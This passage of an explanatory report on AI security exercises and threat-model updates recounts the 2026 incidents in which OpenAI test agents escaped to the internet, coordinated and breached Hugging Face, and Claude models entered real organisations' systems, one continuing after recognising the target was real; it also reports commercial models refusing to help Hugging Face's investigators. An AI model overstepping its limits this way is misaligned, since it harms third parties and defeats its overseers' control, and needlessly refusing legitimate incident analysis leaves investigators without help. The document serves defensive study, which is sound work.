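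| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert led back to the same kind of test | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials in their evidence matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | They told Hugging Face and began containing the damage |

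The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. In the first week of July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that the agents were messaging each other, or what this meant.

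IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes the view stated in its title, and the dates support it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 22 days before anyone stopped the tests for good. The on-call staff had some excuse in June, because a hacking test is bound to produce signs of hacking. By 5 July they had less of an excuse, because the agents had taken over a service that the test was only supposed to use.

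Delay did harm even on the last day. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and by 14:43 the agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Staff began to shut down the tests at 17:37. Finding every running version of the models took longer. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic.

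The incident was more conventional for Hugging Face because the intruder was an outsider. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and its staff fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

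Hugging Face then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's. These refusals inspired an inject in the model-weights scenario. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which finished in hours an analysis that the company says would usually take days. Because this model ran on the company's own machines, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed in-house. Hugging Face did not present the episode as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

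Better exchange of evidence might have shortened the incident. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company has published when Hugging Face found it. If Hugging Face already had the name on 17 July, when OpenAI called about its own data, the companies could have made the connection three days earlier, before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. But OpenAI would have had to ask whether anything in the evidence pointed to OpenAI, which it had no reason to do yet.

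### July 2026: Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest happened in April.

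This happened because neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, knew that the models had internet access. Anthropic had told the models they had none, and those that came across real systems mostly took them for part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped on its own once it recognised this.

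Anthropic responded quickly once it began its review on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, had identified the three incidents by Friday and notified the organisations on Monday. The defences of the two it could reach at first had failed to detect an intruder for up to three months, depending on the incident. Both organisations learned of it only because Anthropic, the intruder's developer, told them.

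Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that a third tester, the UK AI Security Institute, reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so checking that the test environment was sealed would not have prevented the incident.

### Which problems people had rehearsed

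The next table compares that summer's problems with the exercises whose content is at least partly public. "None" means that no published scenario covers the problem. CISA has not released its second scenario in full, and companies may have practised for any of these problems in private.

| Problem in the real incidents | Published exercise that covered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs that could mean a fault or an attack | CISA's first exercise | OpenAI let the test run after the first alert |
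| Comparing evidence with another organisation | CISA's first exercise | OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection three days after they first spoke |
| Deciding when to escalate | RAND's exercises, for governments | OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the early signals |
| Relying on the developer's own account | RAND's exercises, for governments | OpenAI had two research groups review the models' behaviour |
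| A developer's own model as the intruder | None with a developer among the players | OpenAI stopped the tests 22 days after the first alert |
| AI tools that refuse to help investigators | None | Hugging Face changed models partway through |
| Telling a victim that has noticed nothing | None | Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations at first |
| A test partner's false belief about internet access | None | Anthropic discovered the error by reviewing old runs |

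Organisers had anticipated many coordination problems but not, at least in public, an intruder that belonged to the organisation holding the exercise. In such an incident, the blue team has an innocent explanation for the strange traffic, which is that it comes from a colleague's experiment. Stopping the intruder also means stopping the company's own research. The company may know about the harm before the victim does, so it has to decide how soon to tell them and how much to admit.

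The event doesn't fit neatly into CISA's division between security and safety. The models had no lawful authority to enter Hugging Face's systems, so it looks like a security incident under the playbook's definition. But the cause was a model misbehaving without an outside attacker, which is one of the safety problems CISA set aside. OpenAI had the same difficulty internally and concluded that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is now defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must respond, and who may pause a system, notify the affected parties or approve a restart. These are close to the thresholds that officials in RAND's exercises lacked.

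A tabletop alone would probably have missed the AI tools' refusals, since players can only say that a model would go through the logs. The team has to test the model on the logs of an old attack, which takes an afternoon. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, written for the law firm Allens, Bloch suggests that boards ask whether the company could use AI effectively during an incident. Boards should expect the answer to include the result of a test.

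A tabletop exercise attended by both Anthropic and Irregular might have been better at exposing the misunderstanding between them. If the facilitator had announced that a model under test had just contacted a stranger's server, Anthropic's staff would have called this impossible because the environment had no internet connection. Irregular's engineer might then have asked who was supposed to have closed the connection. Neither company knew it was open, so the discussion could only have raised doubt, and someone would still have had to check the network.

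The incidents partly support both Lucas and the participants quoted by Axios. Lucas was right about detection at the organisations that didn't notice Claude, and Hugging Face contained its intruder with ordinary methods. OpenAI's case fits his view less well, because detection worked on 27 June and again on 5 July, but staff misread the alerts, largely because the suspect was an AI model doing a hacking test. A fully separate procedure for AI still seems a mistake, since someone on call at night would first have to decide which procedure applies. It would be better to add a few AI-specific steps to the ordinary plan, covering who may stop a model, how to find every running copy, which AI tools the investigators may use, and when to treat a test as an attack.

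### How strong the evidence is

None of this shows whether exercises make companies respond better. OpenAI took part in CISA's first exercise, which opened with ambiguous warning signs, and two years later its staff misjudged ambiguous warning signs. CISA didn't name Hugging Face among the participants, yet Hugging Face detected and stopped its intruder. These outcomes don't prove the exercise was useless, because the two companies faced different problems, the people on call in 2026 may never have heard of the exercise, and both companies may have held others in private. Measuring an effect would require comparing similar companies with and without exercises, or the same teams before and after one, and no organiser has published either comparison.

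Most of the accounts also come from organizations with an interest in presenting their exercises favorably. CISA and Scale described their own event, and the central banks described theirs. RAND's account is the most informative because it was peer reviewed and reports what the officials found difficult. However, it records only what participants discussed and came to want, and does not measure how quickly or how well they made decisions. The same issues dominated all three of RAND's sessions, so they are unlikely to be the product of one unusual group. But every group played the same scenario, which included a state-funded developer and would lead any group of ministers to discuss such developers.

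Follow-up exercises are even rarer. An organiser could run a new scenario with the same players a year later to see whether they now had a threshold or a working telephone number. RAND's exercises are recent, so follow-ups may still happen. More than two years have passed since CISA's two exercises, and no follow-up has been published.

The real incidents are much better documented than the exercises. OpenAI and Hugging Face each described the same break-in, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation. Within six days of OpenAI's disclosure, a group of security chiefs released the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Readers can check these accounts against each other, which they can't do with a press release about a tabletop. OpenAI still chose what to put in its report, and the advisers IANS consulted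 thought the report left open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

To build a better exercise from that record, a facilitator could present OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July with the names and dates changed, and see when the players stop the test. Many security staff now know the story and would stop it immediately, so the facilitator should also include a few alerts from tests that turned out to be harmless. A team that stops all of those too is relying on what it knows about the Hugging Face incident, and would halt its company's research if it treated real alerts the same way.

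## Turning findings into changes in the threat model

An exercise makes an organisation safer only if someone changes something afterwards. Listing remedies in the after-action report may be enough to get a mail filter repaired. But if the organisation's reason for trusting the filter stays in the threat model, the organisation will misdirect its next budget and its next exercise.

### From observation to permanent check

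The firm with the AI assistant can follow its finding about an alert through six steps. The blue team should receive this alert when the assistant opens a price file and then sends something out.

1. Record the observation. The note-taker writes that the alert appeared at 10:14 and an analyst closed it at 10:15 without opening it, and that the same thing happened in three of four runs. "The alert is useless" would be a conclusion, and possibly a wrong one if the analyst was covering for two colleagues that morning.
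2. Identify the assumption it contradicts. The threat model lists an alert to the blue team as a defence, and the alert did reach the team. The false assumption is that someone reads it, which nobody had written down.
3. Revise the entry. The firm keeps the old wording with its date, so that people can later see what changed and why.
4. Choose a remedy, an owner and a deadline. The owner is one named person, because a department can't be asked on a Monday morning why nothing has happened.
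5. Retest. Someone other than the person who made the repair runs the case again, with varied wording.
6. Keep the test. The firm repeats it whenever the supplier updates the model or anyone changes the filter, the permissions or the alert.

The second step is the hardest, because people rarely write down what seems obvious to them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises AI developers to state the assumptions behind a threat model, including the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable different attackers are. A firm that has done this can check after an exercise which assumptions still hold. Otherwise it has to infer its assumptions from what surprised people during the exercise.

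After a purple-team exercise on 4 March, the firm's entry for the price list might change like this:

| Line of the entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How | A mail with hidden instructions | The same, or an instruction that an earlier mail left in the assistant's memory |
| Filter | Strips invisible text | Strips invisible text, but does nothing about instructions in ordinary text |
| Approval rule | Holds mail to outside addresses | The same; it held the message in five of five runs |
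| Alert | Reaches the blue team | Reaches the blue team, which closed it unread in three of four runs |

The approval rule passed its test, and the firm still records the result because five successful runs are better than an untested belief. If a finding contradicts nothing in the threat model, either the threat model has a gap or the finding doesn't matter much. The quickest way to tell is to ask what an attacker would gain from it.

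### What a finding can alter

It helps to sort findings by the part of the threat model they change, because different people have to act on them.

| What changes | Example at the firm | New wording in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | The supplier's engineer mentions that a subcontractor's staff can read the assistant's logs | A further "who" line, for someone who needs no malicious mail |
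| The route | An instruction survives in the assistant's memory after someone deletes the mail | A further "how" line |
| The strength of a defence | Analysts close the alert unread | The same defence with its test result |
| Dependence on a supplier | The supplier keeps logs for seven days, and the firm had counted on ninety | "We can investigate only the past week", with the supplier's name |
| Ownership of a decision | Nobody knows who may switch off the assistant for 400 people | "Nobody", until the firm appoints someone |

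A dependence on a supplier is easy to mistake for a weak defence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) treats agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, the companies deploying agents and users. It adds that choices about memory, tool permissions and how agents delegate work can limit a weakness or make it worse. The firm sets its assistant's permissions, but the supplier decides how the memory works. If the firm files the memory problem under "defences", it will go to a blue team that can't fix it. The firm needs a change from the supplier, or a permission it can withdraw in the meantime.

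Purple-team exercises mostly correct beliefs about defences, because each test case pairs an attack with the defence that should stop it. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, for example, the testers first believed that OpenAI's other protections made two flaws harmless, but the test proved them wrong. Tabletops mostly correct beliefs about people and partners, because participants discuss those. In RAND's sessions, officials discovered that they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, which no attack on a system would have shown them.

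There are exceptions. Two teams drafting rules of engagement may find that nobody knows who can halt a live system, and an engineer at a tabletop may point out that a supposed defence was removed last year. No organiser has published a count of findings by type, so the division is based on how the exercises work and a few published cases.

Neither format is good at finding new attackers, because the organisers choose the attacker beforehand. An organisation needs outside information to find them. The Frontier Model Forum wants threat model updates to draw on threat intelligence, capability assessments, security research and incident reports. The incidents of July 2026 gave every AI developer a reason to list the model it is testing as a possible intruder.

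Organisations also have to rank their findings, since they can't fix everything at once. Security teams often rate software flaws on a common severity scale called CVSS. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks, which takes account of the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. This could help developers decide which jailbreaks to deal with first. Such scales don't cover an unread alert, so the organisation has to estimate how much it raises the chance of a loss.

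### A theft route in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI developer wants to know how often a serious attempt to steal its training data would succeed. A thief has to get into the network, avoid detection and reach files worth stealing. The developer's threat model puts the chances of these steps at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.09, or nine thefts in 100 attempts.

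In a purple-team exercise, the red team moves through the network ten times and sets off one alert, which suggests that a thief would avoid detection nine times out of ten. The blue team fixes its detection rules, and the red team's next ten runs set off seven alerts.

| | Entry | No detection | Access to valuable files | Theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed before the exercise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
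| After the first test (1 alert in 10 runs) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| After the repair (7 alerts in 10 runs) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

If the test result is right, the figure was 0.135 all along and the developer's estimate of 0.09 was a third too low. The increase doesn't mean that security got worse. The sponsor should hear this before seeing the table, or the exercise may look like the cause of the problem.

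The calculation is most useful for comparing remedies. Suppose the developer restricted access to files instead of repairing its alerts, so that only a quarter of undetected intruders would reach anything valuable. The total would fall from 0.135 to 0.0675. Repairing the alerts would lower it to 0.045, so that is the better choice if the two cost the same. Doing both would lower it to 0.0225.

The exercise measured only the middle figure, and the other two are still guesses. If the true chance of entry is 0.6, the total after the repair is 0.09, the same as the developer's estimate at the start.

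The products look more precise than they are, partly because ten runs is a small sample. By the Wilson interval, also used for the 60-run example, one alert in ten runs is compatible with a true alert rate of about 2% to 40%, and seven in ten with about 40% to 89%. Even if the other two figures are right, the chance of theft could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.15 before the repair and from 0.02 to 0.09 after it. The repair very probably helped, though how much is far less clear. If it had done nothing, a difference this large between two sets of ten independent runs would arise only about 2% of the time.

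The steps also depend on one another. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each one describes attackers who have already completed the earlier steps, but people tend to estimate each step separately. Suppose one attacker in five is an expert with a 0.9 chance at every step, and the rest are amateurs with chances of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.4. The averages across all attackers are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, as in the last row of the table. But experts succeed 73% of the time and amateurs less than 1%, so the overall probability is 0.153, more than three times the table's figure. Experts would commit about 95% of the thefts, so the developer would do better to write separate entries for experts and amateurs than to average them.

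Finally, attackers adapt. The three runs that raised no alert after the repair may have had something in common, such as copying files very slowly. A thief who works this out will copy slowly every time. The chance of avoiding detection then approaches 1 and the total approaches 0.15, slightly worse than before the repair. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that safeguards against misuse can become less effective as attackers find new ways round them.

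The threat model should include "7 alerts in 10 runs, 4 March" beside the 0.3 miss rate, along with the attack the red team used. Otherwise, a colleague can't tell whether the 0.3 came from ten runs, a thousand runs or someone's intuition.

### When nobody may switch the model off

The same developer holds a tabletop exercise in which an inject reveals that strangers are steering a model used by paying customers. The duty manager says the head of engineering would shut the model down. The head of engineering thought only the chief executive could do that, and the chief executive had assumed the duty manager would already have done it.

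This finding has no sensible place in the theft calculation. It isn't one step on one route, because it weakens every entry that relies on a shutdown, and it stops mattering once somebody has the authority. The developer could record it as follows:

- Observation: in the tabletop of 14 May, three people each named someone else as the person who could shut down the model.
- Assumption contradicted: "We can take any model offline within 15 minutes." Engineers had timed the switch but not the decision to use it.
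- Revised entry: shutdown doesn't count as a defence outside office hours. This applies to all seven entries that list it.
- Remedy: the duty manager may shut down any model for up to four hours without asking. Restarting it takes the approval of the heads of engineering and security.
- Owner and deadline: the chief operating officer, 30 June.
- Retest: one night in July, a colleague rings the duty manager with a realistic report, and the manager has to shut down a test copy.
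- Permanent check: the same call every quarter, and within a week of any change to the rota.

This remedy makes stopping easier than restarting because a needless shutdown annoys customers for a few hours, whereas a premature restart lets the attacker back in.

OpenAI made a comparable change after its real incident. Besides the new rules on who may stop and restart a run, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a time limit for the most severe alerts. The company now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

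The company has also made the switch faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and stops output if the system goes down. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, cites an alert that did not trigger the expected stop as one reason for OpenAI to revise its procedures. The decision can now take 30 minutes, about fifty times as long as the shutdown, so OpenAI would probably learn more from a tabletop on how its staff use that time than from another test of the switch.

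Such remedies can be expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that its new continuous monitoring takes about 20% more computing power, relative to the work it covers. A remedy that expensive needs an owner who controls a large budget.

### What companies have published

Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, provides an example of the last step, keeping the test. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) describes a red-team exercise on whether a model still followed safety instructions when their wording changed. Testers found a weakness by hand, and the company turned the data into a robustness evaluation that it ran on later versions of the model.

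The framework also ties launch decisions to test results. Cohere considers a model ready for launch when its tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched, and its Chief Scientist has the final say. But a weakness that the previous version already had doesn't count as a regression, so if an attack worked on 30% of tries last year and still does, the new model can pass. A company that wants its findings to lead to repairs also needs a fixed target for each test, such as an attack success rate of 5%.

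Cohere doesn't report what the robustness evaluation found, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever delayed a release. The exercise red-teamed a model's behaviour, without a blue team watching for alerts. The company called the document its first published version and said it would update it, but no later version appears to be public.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report covers the earlier steps. It recommends that developers start with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique, each stage of the attack and the likely damage. Developers then look for the stages where attackers would otherwise get stuck and an AI model could help them most. The report suggests tabletop exercises as one method, so here they help write the initial threat model. It also suggests linking each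 threat to a particular test of the AI model's abilities and updating the threat model as new information comes in.

The report deals with people who misuse a model to attack others, and explicitly excludes measures that protect the models themselves. A developer worried about the theft of its weights can still use the same method, linking each entry to a purple-team test case. The report draws on discussions among the Frontier Model Forum's member companies and says that several of them have made threat modelling part of their risk management, but it gives no example of a finding that changed a threat model. In September 2026 it was still the latest technical report on the Forum's *Publications* list, though shorter briefs on agents and incident response had followed.

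The natural place for a company to promise to act on findings is its safety framework, which sets out how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which could check whether anyone had carried out the remedies.

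Cohere came last in the study, despite its useful example. One reason may be that the study covers catastrophic risks, while Cohere chose to focus on risks it can observe or measure today. The study also scores companies on their written commitments, which can be more or less than what they do in practice.

OpenAI's published plans for threat models still leave this step open. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to judging the likelihood of severe harm with threat models that take its safeguards into account, so a test that reveals a weak safeguard should change that judgment. But AI Lab Watch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the appendix on security consists mostly of principles, such as "Comprehensive Security Threat Models". OpenAI also said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was still developing threat models for some risks,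 including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, goes further, with sections on responding to safety incidents, getting advice from outside experts, and assessing and updating the framework. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. In August, eWeek reported that another version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way.

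The most promising idea is in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. Under such a rule, a finding that disproved part of the argument could hold up the training run until someone dealt with it. That would be a much stronger incentive than a deadline in an after-action report. For now, OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration.

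None of these commitments obliges a developer to revise its threat model by a set date after a failed exercise. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine may discourage companies from publishing firm deadlines, even if they set them internally.

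Britain's AI Security Institute may add some shared expectations. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, especially now that risks appear during development. The institute wants to work out best practice with developers and says it isn't trying to make anything compulsory.

### Why findings get lost

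TLP labels can stop people from writing down an important fact, such as the supplier's seven-day limit on keeping logs if its engineer revealed it under TLP:RED. The firm can still record what it doesn't know, because that isn't the supplier's confidential information: "We have no written assurance of how long the supplier keeps our logs." The person responsible for that entry then asks the supplier for written assurance through the normal channels, or requests a log from ten days ago to see whether the supplier still has it.

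Findings without owners are probably more common. They tend to concern something between two teams' responsibilities, or something one team noticed and another needed to know. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, as early as late May 2026, but this didn't reach the leaders who handled the security incident in July. The sponsor of an exercise can prevent this by taking ownership of any finding still without an owner after a week, which usually speeds up the search for someone else. If the fix has to come from a supplier, the owner should still be an employee, with a date on which the firm will withdraw the assistant's permission if no fix has arrived. An owner may also accept a risk, as long as the threat model records who decided this and when the firm will review it.

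Some organisations fix everything but are then ready only for the scenario they rehearsed. Keeping old tests makes this worse if nobody adds new ones, because the defences improve against a fixed list and the pass rate rises towards 100%. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble the one in July. One precaution is to ask which other entries rely on the same assumption as each finding. If analysts close price-file alerts unread, they may well do the same with alerts about customer records, so the next exercise should test those. Each exercise should also cover some entries that nobody has tested. The published frameworks offer little help with this, since most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

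With AI systems, the supplier may replace the model before the retest, which can make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. Suppose a hidden instruction worked in eight of ten runs in March. The firm adds a filter rule, the supplier installs a new model in April, and the attack fails in all ten runs in May. The rule may have stopped the attack, or the new model may ignore the instruction. To find out, the firm has to switch off the rule on a replica and run the attack again. If the attack works only once in ten runs without the rule, the May failures are almost no evidence that the rule works, and the red team needs a stronger attack to test it.

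Replacing a model can also disable a defence that worked. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of harmful content, typically need retraining for each new version of the model. A developer that relies on a probe should rerun the test for every new version, even if the old one passed recently. Rules outside the model last longer. The firm's approval rule for outgoing mail doesn't depend on which model wrote the message, so its March test result is still useful in May, as long as nobody has changed the assistant's permissions.
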